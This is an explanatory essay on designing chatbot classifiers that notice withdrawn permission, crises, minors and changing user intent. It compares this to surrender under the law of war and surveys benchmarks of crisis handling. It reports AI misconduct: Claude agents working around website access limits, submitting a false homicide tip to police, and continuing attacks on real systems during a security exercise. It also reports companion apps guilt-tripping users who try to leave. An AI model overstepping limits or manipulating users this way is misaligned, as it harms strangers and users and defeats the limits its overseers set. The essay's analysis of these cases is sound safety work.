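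The paper's main figure, 37%, is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to 31%. The abstract calls the farewells "real", but only the apps' replies were real, not the users.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, claimed that the chatbot would suffer, or described grabbing the user's arm. Only about 12 of the 374 manipulative replies ignored the goodbye. In nearly all the rest, the app had recognized that the user was leaving and produced a reply that discouraged it. Flourish's score shows that an app can answer a goodbye properly, and the researchers suspect that the difference is whether an app makes money from the time people spend on it.

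To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for about 16 seconds. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.6 and stayed for about 98 seconds. Curiosity explained much of this effect, anger played a part when the replies were pushier, and enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving.

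The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have minded staying. A minute and a half is also a small loss, and friends often say "one more thing" to each other. The case against these replies is stronger when the user is trying to leave for good. In an interview for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a woman described trying to end her relationship with a possessive companion, which begged her not to leave and mentioned self-harm and suicide. A human partner who said that would be putting her under severe pressure, and it is hard to see why it should be acceptable from a product.

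Most conversations contain no farewell, so silence usually means that the user has left. *A Life of Its Own* describes a companion called Miru that sends a casual hello when the user has been quiet for a long time or hasn't replied, but first checks whether the user has recently been active. Another companion, N.E.K.O, stops contacting users for a while after they say goodbye, which doesn't help the larger number who close the app without saying anything.

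### Detecting a crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap. Because ChatGPT has so many users, these small percentages represent a large number of people.

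Such low rates make detection difficult. Suppose that 0.15% of users are in crisis and that a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, which means that it flags 95% of people in crisis, and a specificity of 99%, which means that it correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else. For a million users, the results would be:

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
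| No alarm | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 alarms are correct, or about 12%. The detector is good by most standards, but so few people are in crisis that the 1% of other people it wrongly flags far outnumber them. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely change the share of correct alarms, while raising the specificity to 99.9% would increase it to about 59%.

The same arithmetic affects the 0.15% estimate. If OpenAI had counted the alarms from a detector like this one, it would have reported that 1.1% of users were in crisis. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly, so 0.15% is best read as a rough estimate.

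By the decision rule for classifiers, a 12% chance that someone is in crisis justifies a response if withholding it from a person in crisis is more than about seven times as bad as giving it to a person who is not. A gentle question or a helpline number easily passes this test, because a person who didn't need it loses almost nothing. Sending the police to someone's home does not pass, because about seven in eight visits would be mistakes and some would be frightening or dangerous.

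Asking a question also gives the chatbot new evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of flagged users who are in crisis say yes when the chatbot asks whether they are thinking of suicide, and that 5% of the other flagged users do. A yes would raise the probability that the user is in crisis from 12% to about 70%. A user who says no could still be in crisis, because people in crisis may hide it, so the chatbot could keep the possibility in mind as the conversation went on.

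OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that the company trains its models to respond supportively and to direct people who express suicidal intent to a helpline, such as 988 in the United States. Separate classifiers block replies that break the safety rules. As of August 2025, human reviewers handled threats to other people, and the company did not report users at risk of suicide to the police, out of respect for their privacy. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company then began moving conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it says apply the safety guidelines more consistently. This is a sensible response to an alarm that is usually false, since most users will hardly notice the switch.

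OpenAI acknowledged that harmful content sometimes gets through because a classifier underestimates how serious it is. Other companies' models also seem to judge severity unevenly. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 840 prompts that described symptoms of depression and anxiety at four levels of severity. The models referred people to human help much more often for mild symptoms than for none, but they differed greatly in how they responded to worse symptoms.

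Recognizing a crisis doesn't guarantee a good response. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in which clinicians wrote the user's messages. The median model met 71% of the clinicians' criteria and the best met 88%, while replies by clinicians met 99%. In 35% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still left out at least one recommended step for connecting the person with help.

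### When someone in crisis refuses help

A user in crisis may also refuse a helpline. Two of the changes then conflict, because the refusal is real but the user is still in danger.

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2026 test of 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

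Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply, but they differed in how long they persisted when the person refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually kept making it through all ten refusals. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

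A chatbot can stop making referrals and still attend to the user's safety. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply during the refusals. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept making referrals but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The chatbots that stopped referring sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, the opposite of what suicide-prevention training for laypeople teaches.

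That training offers a way to respect a person's refusal without ignoring the danger, which is to ask why they refused. Somebody who fears that a helpline will call the police needs a different answer from somebody who has tried one and found it useless. The chatbots asked about obstacles to getting outside help in only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged it after a refusal. Nepal and colleagues caution that nobody has tested which approach leads more people to seek help. Their script repeated the same refusals whatever the chatbot said, and they tested models without the extra instructions that consumer apps may add.

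The chatbots took some account of how serious the first disclosure was. The odds that a chatbot would return to the subject of help after the change of topic were ten times as high when the user had expressed an intention to act as when the user had expressed only a passive wish to be dead. This is reasonable, because a user who starts asking about castles has given little evidence that the danger is over.

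### What California requires

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, as Nepal and colleagues note. As passed in 2025, the law (SB 243) also requires operators to publish their procedures for such cases and, from July 2027, to report each year how many referrals they have made. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue.

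When the operator knows that a user is a minor, the law also requires the chatbot to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

All 17 chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' test did roughly what the law requires when the user first disclosed suicidal thoughts. They differed widely only after the first refusal, and no current law specifies what a chatbot should do then. The number of referrals is also a poor measure of safety, since a chatbot that repeats a helpline number ten times will have more referrals than one that persuades a user to call.

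The word "knows" matters as much as any of the duties, because a duty that depends on actual knowledge gives an operator some reason not to find out who its users are. It is unclear whether a program's estimate that someone is probably 15 counts as knowledge. Article 41, by contrast, protects people whom an attacker should have recognized as out of combat.

### Estimating a user's age

Companies have begun to estimate users' ages. OpenAI published its approach in January 2026 and Meta announced AI-based age checks that May, according to the bibliography of *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026). OpenAI's system estimates age from the age the user gave, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT applies its restrictions for teenagers. Adults it misjudges can prove their age with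 a selfie through an outside verification company.

Minors are much more common among users than people in crisis, so a detector of minors would raise a smaller share of false alarms than an equally accurate detector of crises. If 10% of users were minors, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right in 91% of its alarms. But age detectors are unlikely to be that accurate, because a person's behaviour doesn't change on their eighteenth birthday. With 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, fewer than half the alarms would be right, and the detector would miss a fifth of the minors. Companies have published little about their real error rates.

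A user's messages can provide more evidence that they are a minor, such as a mention of homework or a parent's rules. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) presents a method for combining such clues across several messages. The paper describes the result as a risk assessment that does not verify age, warns against using it alone to trigger serious automated actions, and recommends human review and a way to appeal. Inferring age this way also means analysing private conversations for personal details that the user chose not to give. Turning off sexual content on the basis of a guess seems acceptable because an adult can reverse it, but deleting an account and its history would not be.

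None of this is necessary when a child says how old they are. Some of the Replika reviewers complained that sexual role-play continued after they said they were minors. In a role-play the statement may describe a character, but the chatbot should stop the sexual content in either case.

### Do safeguards wear out in long conversations?

OpenAI said in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks its own rules. In October the company reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations.

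OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that ChatGPT can now also draw on "safety summaries", short factual notes about signs of danger in earlier conversations. A separate model writes the notes, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. This addresses a weakness, because a question that looks innocent may be alarming from someone who was in despair the day before.

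OpenAI says that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but this is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a rise from 40% to 60% and one from 64% to 96% would both fit. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain mistakes, and a mistaken summary could affect several later conversations. It is also hard to say when a summary should expire, because recovery from a crisis isn't marked by a definite act like the one through which a surrendered soldier loses protection.

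Independent tests still find more failures in longer conversations. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, had ten models play companions in 1,300 invented situations, while another model played a user who tried to draw out a particular kind of harmful behaviour. The average share of conversations in which the companion behaved harmfully rose with length:

| Length of conversation | All ten models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-32B |
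| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 turn | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 turns | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 turns | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 turns | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

These results do not show that safeguards wear out, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail even if the risk per turn stays the same. If every turn had carried an independent 9.8% risk, just over half of the seven-turn conversations would have gone wrong. In the conversations that did go wrong, the first failure came most often at the second or third turn and less often after that. The results are better evidence that testing a single reply misses most problems and that the choice of model matters more than the length of the conversation. Seven turns is also far too short to reveal the kind of decline that OpenAI described.

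In *DistressBench*, models met 68.5% of the criteria in multi-turn conversations and 74.2% in single-turn ones. The gap is modest, and may be partly because the longer conversations were harder.

### Losing track of what the user wants

A model may also fail to keep up with an ordinary change of mind. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that models get lost. The researchers took tasks that models usually solve when given all the information at once, such as maths problems or requests for code, and had a simulated user reveal that information one piece at a time. All 15 models did worse across more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The abstract gives an average drop of 39%, while the introduction reports a fall from about 90% to 65%, a drop of 28%.

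The models' best results fell only slightly, but their results varied much more. The models tended to guess at missing details, give a complete answer too early, and keep relying on it even after new information showed it was wrong. A chatbot that keeps relying on its first impression of the user could make the same mistake with "ok enough lol". However, the users in Laban and colleagues' study only added details and never changed their minds.

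Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested changes of mind directly. Their simulated users revealed details gradually, revised earlier ones (asking for a restaurant in New York, then in Brooklyn) and switched to related tasks. Each conversation contained six such changes and ended with a request whose correct answer the researchers already knew. The percentages of correct answers for three of the nine models were:

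| Task | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths | 99 → 80.5 | 98 → 82 | 96.5 → 78.5 |
| Database queries | 80 → 71 | 75 → 72 | 76 → 53 |
| Web research | 65 → 57 | 51 → 40 | 36 → 15 |
| Software repair | 86 → 80 | 86 → 84 | 76 → 76 |

When the researchers varied one type of change at a time on the maths problems, increasing only the number of revisions also led to more errors. The maths result is the most striking because the models almost never get these problems wrong otherwise. But all nine models scored between 73% and 83%, and GPT 5.5 did no better than its two predecessors. Such similar scores suggest that some of the scripted conversations may have been confusing for any reader. The software test had only 50 problems, so GPT 5.5's drop there amounts to three of them. Three other models scored zero on it, and at least one of these had used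 up its allowed actions searching through files.

Other tests support the general finding but add exceptions. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse when information arrived in pieces. How much worse depended on the task and the model, and the models that did best on complete instructions were not always the most robust. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the effect in systems that look up documents before answering, but at least one model kept nearly all of its accuracy. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models have the necessary ability but misread what the user wants. They recovered much of the loss with a method aimed at that misreading.

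The direction of Laban and colleagues' result still holds, but the 39% figure describes models from early 2025 and should not be applied to current ones. Several stronger models have also appeared since Tack and colleagues ran their tests. All of these tests use tasks with a correct answer, so they don't measure whether a model notices that a user has had enough of harsh criticism, where mistakes are harder to score. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for mental health conversations, comes closer. In it, one way a safe conversation can become unsafe is for the model to continue with earlier advice after the user's circumstances have changed.

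### Agents on real websites

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, for example by clicking through websites and filling in forms. The person whose permission matters is often a stranger who runs the website. A user can tell an agent to collect data, but cannot give it permission to get around the owner's paywall.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that some of these actions happened during tests and some during the company's own use of the model. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have and got around limits on access to public data.

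Anthropic called most of this "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. In these cases the model must have registered the restriction in some sense, because it found a way around it. But it may have treated the restriction as a technical obstacle, like a broken link, and not as somebody's decision to refuse access. The public accounts don't show which it did, so it is unclear whether Claude needs to get better at recognizing refusals or at obeying them.

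The case that drew the most attention did not involve a refusal. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

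The instructions amounted to an open policy, and no list of prohibitions could have covered every page on the internet. The model therefore had to notice that this form, unlike a newsletter sign-up, went to detectives investigating a real death. It either did not notice or submitted the form anyway. The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police learned of it from Anthropic more than two months later and objected that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

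Some earlier incidents give better evidence on whether Claude recognizes that a target is real. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a cybersecurity exercise connected to the internet. Several models, including Claude Mythos 5, then broke into real systems. Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and reran it. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but continued the attack.

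Better recognition would not have been enough, at least in that experiment. Anthropic adds that the models stayed within their assigned exercise and sometimes tried to stop, and that such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October incidents were milder, but they show that models also work around restrictions outside security exercises.

An agent that mistakes a simulated target for a real one spoils a test, but the opposite mistake may harm a stranger. If that second mistake is 99 times as bad, the agent should stop once it sees at least a 1% chance that the target is real. Anthropic is not relying on its models' judgment about this for now, and has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

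## Which legal rules carry over to AI classifiers

A chatbot's developers have to decide in advance what it should do when it has incomplete evidence that a person's wishes or situation have changed. Lawyers have worked on a similar problem since the Lieber Code. Five features of the doctrine they developed make good design rules for classifiers, although each needs some adjustment.

### A "no" from one detector answers only one question

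The law of war has several separate routes to protection, so it didn't matter how the two shipwrecked men in the 2025 boat strike had waved. For a chatbot in a romantic role-play, the argument runs as follows:

1. Several facts can each make it wrong to continue. The user may have said stop, may be 13, or may have just revealed a crisis.
2. Evidence about one of these facts reveals little about the others. A child may never say stop.
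3. A detector that finds no request to stop has therefore ruled out only a request to stop.
4. The chatbot should continue only if the chance that any of these facts is true is low enough.

Because of the fourth step, the system should combine the detectors' probabilities before it applies the threshold. Suppose that the detectors for a refusal, a child and a crisis each give a probability of 0.3, and that the threshold is 0.5. None reaches the threshold alone. But if the three conditions are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, which is above the threshold.

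The main objection is that false alarms also add up. If five independent detectors each raise a false alarm on one message in 100, a 20-message conversation has a 63% chance of at least one. Few people would use a product that ended the conversation at every alarm. The rule works only if the response is small and fits the alarm. For example, the system could pause and ask a question when it suspects a refusal, and if it suspects that the user is a child, it could end the romance but keep helping with homework.

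### Judge the system by the evidence it had

An attacker who sincerely believed that nobody was surrendering may still have broken Article 41, because the test is what a reasonable combatant would have recognized. Chatbots need the same standard, based on what a careful reader of the conversation would have concluded at the time. The developer chooses the detector, so if a low score were a defence, a company could protect itself by using a less accurate detector or by giving it fewer messages to classify. The user can't see or control the score, but both sides can see the conversation.

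People who review a complaint should read the transcript without the classifier's score and stop at the disputed message, because signals look clearer to anyone who knows what happened next. If the system used notes from earlier conversations, the reviewers need those too.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar standard for suicide risk. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) asks for a supportive response when the context strongly suggests danger, even if the user hasn't stated any intention. One example is a user who has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope.

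But careful readers disagree, and there is no agreed way to decide which one is reasonable. This is a real weakness when the aim is to punish someone, but it matters less for design. If half the readers think a user has said stop, the chatbot should at least have asked whether the user wanted to stop. The reasonable-reader standard is also a minimum. If a classifier detects a signal that most readers would miss, the system should act on it, just as a soldier who notices more than most would have to.

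### Permission needs fresh evidence

A writer's permission for a chatbot to be harsh is valid only while the writer still wants harshness. People often change their minds without saying so, so the permission should expire without fresh evidence, as a weapon's permission to attack does when smoke blocks its view of the target. Suppose that after each round, 1% of the writers who still want harshness silently stop wanting it. If staying harsh with a writer who has had enough is nine times as bad as softening too early, the permission should lapse once the chance that the writer has had enough reaches 10%, which happens after 11 rounds.

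OpenAI applies this idea to agents. Before a model starts a complex task, it and the user agree on what it may do, spend and access. Every agreement must include a "shutdown timer", after which the model stops until the user confirms a new agreement.

The best objection, from the same document, is that frequent requests for confirmation may train users to approve everything automatically, and an automatic approval is not fresh evidence. But most of the evidence can come from the user's ordinary replies. A writer who replies "ouch, fair, here's page two" has renewed the permission by carrying on. The chatbot needs to ask only when the replies no longer support the permission, or when it is about to do something much more serious than before.

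Some users would rather choose bluntness once, in a settings menu, and never hear about it again. That seems fine for ordinary bluntness, but less so for cruelty or sexual content, because a setting chosen months ago is weak evidence of what someone wants now.

### Protection should be easier to gain than to lose

The law supports only half of this rule. It makes protection hard to lose, but a soldier must surrender clearly to gain it. A chatbot should follow both halves of the rule.

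Protection should be easy to gain because wrongly continuing usually does more harm than wrongly stopping. It should also be hard to lose because a cruel comment is worse once the person has said stop, since the chatbot is now also ignoring them. If wrongly continuing is nine times as bad as wrongly stopping at first, and 49 times as bad once the person has said stop, the chatbot stops being harsh when the chance that permission has ended reaches 10%, and resumes only when that chance falls below 2%.

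Engineers call such a gap hysteresis. A thermostat has one so that the boiler doesn't switch on and off every few seconds. With a single threshold, a chatbot could alternate between kind and cruel replies as its estimate moved between 9% and 11%.

This can make a chatbot increasingly cautious. The effect of each false alarm persists, so a user who made a joke in the fifth message may still be getting bland answers in the fiftieth. One clear sentence from the user should be enough to reverse the change, but the user may not notice it, so the chatbot should briefly say once what it has stopped doing.

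### Keep the decision open to revision

A prisoner can lose protection and regain it within seconds. A program that stores a final classification of someone can't track such changes or correct its own mistakes. Storing what the person said and when is better, because later evidence can then outweigh it.

If a classification stays open to revision, though, either the user or the system can push to change it. A user classed as a child can write "just kidding, I'm 25", whether or not it is true. A companion app could also keep asking about something the user has refused until the user gives in.

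Whether a system should take a user's word depends on whether the user knows the truth and has a reason to lie. A writer who turned off harsh comments knows whether they want them back, so asking should be enough. A child who wants adult material has a reason to lie about their age, so the system should require more than their word. In either case, the user should be the one to reopen the matter. A chatbot that asks "are you sure?" every few messages after the user has clearly refused is pressuring them.

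### Where the comparison with war fails

A chatbot should stop cruel or sexual talk when the user writes "ok enough lol", even though a soldier who surrendered that vaguely might lawfully be shot because the act was not "clear, unambiguous, and unequivocal". The chatbot should need a less definite signal because an enemy soldier starts out as a lawful target, while a user has not agreed to such talk until they ask for it.

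There is also almost no reason to suspect a trick when a user asks a chatbot to stop, because users aren't enemies. A soldier who fakes a surrender may kill whoever comes to accept it, but a writer who falsely claims to have had enough criticism only gets gentler comments. The worry about this kind of deception, which the law calls perfidy, does carry over to false claims that get users something they otherwise couldn't have, such as claims about their age or profession.

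Unlike most soldiers under fire, an assistant can usually ask the person what they want. But a question can also delay stopping, like the companion apps' "before you go", so the assistant should stop first and ask afterwards. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. Someone who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb, with no sign of wanting to build one, should get the answer. The rule makes sense because a person who plans to hurt someone would lie and everyone else would feel accused. Asking people what they want works much better, since they have little reason to lie about it.

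A chatbot's false alarms each do far less harm than a soldier's, but they affect many more people. An adult gets the version for teenagers, a nurse who asks about overdoses gets a helpline number, and a user who was only laughing has to explain that they are fine. The Model Spec treats such caution as an error in one example, in which a user on a video call walks away from a pan on a lit stove. The model should say nothing until black smoke appears, because an earlier warning would be premature. A chatbot should therefore respond to weak evidence in a way that a person who didn't need the response would hardly mind.

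### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a user's later message replaces an earlier instruction that it contradicts or makes irrelevant. "ok enough lol" therefore cancels "be brutal" if the model takes it as a request to stop. When a model can't tell whether a user is following up or changing the subject, OpenAI wants it to assume that the earlier context still applies if that is plausible, taking into account the time between messages. This is sensible for a question about restaurants, but if a model extended it to harshness, the permission to be harsh would stay in force when it is most doubtful that the user still wants it.

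Under another passage of the Spec, however, models should not direct gratuitous abuse or negativity at a person unless someone explicitly instructs them to, as when a short, balding professor asks for a roast. Context alone can override some of the Spec's defaults, such as the one against swearing, but overriding this one requires an explicit instruction. So if it is unclear whether the instruction still stands, the model should probably stop insulting the writer. But harsh comments about the writer's prose may not count as abuse, so the Spec doesn't fully settle the case.

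OpenAI has since rewritten the document. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the revision of 29 October 2026 organizes it around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. It also adds guidance on context and memory, changes some defaults and removes most of the detailed style guidance.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, is more direct about claims that change what a model may do. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should examine requests that unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be careful. Users may ask for blunt or harsh feedback. Good evidence that a user is a doctor can justify a fuller answer about maximum doses of a medicine, but Claude should remember that some people pretend to be doctors.

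OpenAI builds a similar asymmetry into ChatGPT. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 moves to the teenage version automatically, whereas adults misjudged as teenagers have to prove their age. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that the model should refuse sexualized or violent immersive role-play in the teenage version.

The asymmetry is easy to justify by asking what happens if the claim is false:

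| Claim | Harm if the chatbot accepts it and it is false | Sensible response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "That's enough" | The writer gets gentler comments than they wanted | Accept it |
| "I'm 15" | An adult loses some features for a while | Accept it |
| "I'm 25" | A child gets adult material | Look for other evidence |
| "I'm a doctor" | Someone at risk may learn a dangerous dose | Look for other evidence |

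One drawback is that people learn how the system works. A 15-year-old who finds that mentioning their age removes features will stop mentioning it, so a company can't rely on such statements alone.

Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so the documents are good evidence of what the companies want but weaker evidence of how the models will behave.

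### One message or the whole conversation?

A classifier that judges each message alone is fast, cheap to run, and works without storing the conversation. But nobody can tell from "ok enough lol" alone what the writer has had enough of. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), a study of chat on a gaming platform, points out that the same message can be harmless or part of an attempt to groom a child, depending on the messages around it. The researchers therefore grouped the messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each. They kept the conversations short partly because language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

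Fixed blocks can also separate related messages. If a child says no in line 49 and the other person ignores it in line 52, the two messages end up in different blocks. Overlapping blocks would reduce this problem.

Adding context doesn't help a classifier that hasn't learned to use it. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) tested a widely used toxicity classifier from 2020 on private messages. The classifier did substantially better on isolated messages than on entire conversations, probably because it was trained mainly on short texts. A newer system, based on a large language model that took the conversation into account, did better than both the toxicity classifier and a conventional machine-learning baseline. Context may explain only part of its lead, because the underlying model was also different.

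Classifiers trained on dialogue can score very well. The one in *Calling the Bluff* (2026) identifies the topic, then the warning signs, then the severity and finally the type of harm. On 9,000 test examples, drawn mostly from more than 20 sets of safety tests, it scored an F1 of 0.934 for the type of harm. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and a perfect score is 1. A version built on a different kind of language model reached 0.949. The original judged severity correctly in about 82% of cases.

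These results concern harmful content, not withdrawn permission. A classifier could get a high F1 score by labelling finished conversations correctly and still take four messages to detect that someone had said stop. In a harassment case, that person receives four more abusive messages, even if the delay doesn't change the conversation's label.

It makes sense to use both a single-message classifier, which can catch an explicit "stop" at once, and a slower one that reads the conversation for everything else. The system should pause if either raises an alarm. It should also store refusals separately from the conversation. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may drop parts of a very long conversation without the user knowing. A refusal should still count after the part containing it is dropped, but if the permission is dropped, the chatbot should go back to its ordinary manner.

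### "ok enough lol", turn by turn

The writer posts a short story and asks for brutal criticism, which gives explicit permission to criticize this story only. After the first round they reply "ouch, fair", and after the second "ha, deserved. what about the ending?" Both replies renew the permission. After the third round they write "ok enough lol". This is the first reply to contain a word that usually means stop, and it doesn't ask for anything.

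There are at least five ways to read it. The probabilities here are invented:

| What the writer may mean | Probability | Has permission for harshness ended? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep commenting, but more gently | 35% | Yes |
| No more comments | 25% | Yes |
| That was funny, carry on | 20% | No |
| Enough about the ending, try another scene | 10% | No |
| That hurt, and the "lol" is hiding it | 10% | Yes |

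The readings in which permission has ended have a combined probability of 70%, far above a threshold of 10%. The exact numbers hardly matter, because the chatbot could continue only if it were more than 90% sure that the writer wanted more.

Earlier messages can shift these probabilities. If the writer has put "lol" in every message, it carries almost no information here. If the earlier replies were whole paragraphs and this one is three words, the writer is more likely to be hurt or to have lost interest.

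"Did I upset you?" would embarrass most people who wrote this, and "Do you want me to stop?" makes them repeat themselves. A reply that is easier on the writer would be "Fair enough, I'll drop the brutal act. Want gentler notes, or are we done?" It acts on the most likely readings before asking anything, and the answer separates the two most common ones. A writer who was joking can easily say so. OpenAI similarly suggests that, for trivial questions, its models state an assumption the user can correct.

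While it waits, the chatbot should stop all harsh comments, including jokes that mock the story. If it is also adding notes to the writer's document, it should not post any harsh ones it has already drafted. It can still answer an ordinary question about a comma. It doesn't need to apologize at length or offer a helpline, because nothing in the conversation suggests a crisis.

What happens next depends on the writer:

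| The writer's next step | Does the brutal criticism resume? |
| --- | --- |
| Writes "no no, keep going" | Yes |
| Writes "fine, one more round" | Yes, for one round |
| Pastes a new scene without comment | No, the chatbot comments in its normal tone |
| Asks whether the title works | No, but the answer should be honest |
| Chats about something else for ten messages | No |
| Comes back the next day with another story | No, unless they ask for it again |

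The chatbot should answer honestly about the title, because the writer has withdrawn permission for cruelty but hasn't asked for flattery. If the title is weak, the chatbot can say so kindly.

If the writer asks for one more round, the permission ends when that round does. The writer has already stopped once and is more likely than before to want to stop again, so the chatbot should now need less evidence to pause. A bare "lol" with no new question might be enough.

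### How to test such a classifier

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. A test for changes of status needs dialogues in which someone has marked any message where the status changes. Most of the dialogues should contain no change, as in real use, so that testers can count false alarms per conversation. Some should contain a change that later reverses. The classifier should get the messages one at a time, as a chatbot does, because the task is easier when the whole conversation is available.

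The main result should be the average detection delay, counted in messages, and it must include missed changes. Suppose that 100 dialogues each contain one change. The classifier catches 60 of the changes immediately and 20 one message late. It misses the other 20, and each miss counts as a delay of eight messages because eight more messages follow the change. The average delay is 0.25 messages for the changes it caught but 1.8 for all of them. Testers should also count the harsh replies the chatbot sent after the change.

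Pairs of cases that are nearly identical except for the message show whether a classifier is using the right evidence. The 2025 Model Spec contains one such pair. A user who writes "That makes a lot of sense, thank you" may want to continue, but one who adds "Talk to you later!" is leaving.

Keeping the message and changing the history is just as important. "ok enough lol" could follow three rounds of brutal criticism, or a string of puns that the user asked for, where there is no harshness to stop. A classifier given only the message must give the same answer both times, so it gets one dialogue right in every pair and scores 50%. Testers should therefore count a pair as correct only if the classifier gets both dialogues right. They should also include pairs where the answer should stay the same, such as "ok enough lol" and "okay enough haha".

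The labels should record disagreement between the people who read the dialogues. Suppose that 14 of 20 readers think the writer wants the harshness to stop and six don't. Many datasets would keep only the majority answer, "stop", and this rewards false confidence. The Brier score, a common way to grade probabilities, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better:

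| Classifier's probability of "stop" | Score against the majority answer | Average score against all 20 readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.29 |

The overconfident classifier looks almost perfect when scored against the majority answer. The classifier that reports 0.70 does better when both are scored against all 20 readers, and its answer is also more useful to a chatbot that has to decide whether to ask. A 70% split among 20 readers is only a rough estimate, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

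The choice of readers also matters. *Calling the Bluff* notes that the boundaries of harm vary between communities and platforms, so readers who all talk alike may agree with each other and misread everyone else. The Roblox researchers used a language model to label their conversations, which is much cheaper than using human readers. But if the classifier is built on a similar model, both may misread "lol" in the same way, and their shared mistake would count as a success in the test.

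Testers should also ask the message's writer what they meant, preferably within minutes, before the writer forgets. If the writer wanted to stop and the classifier missed it, the miss was bad luck if hardly any of the readers could tell either, but a fault for the developers to fix if most of them could.
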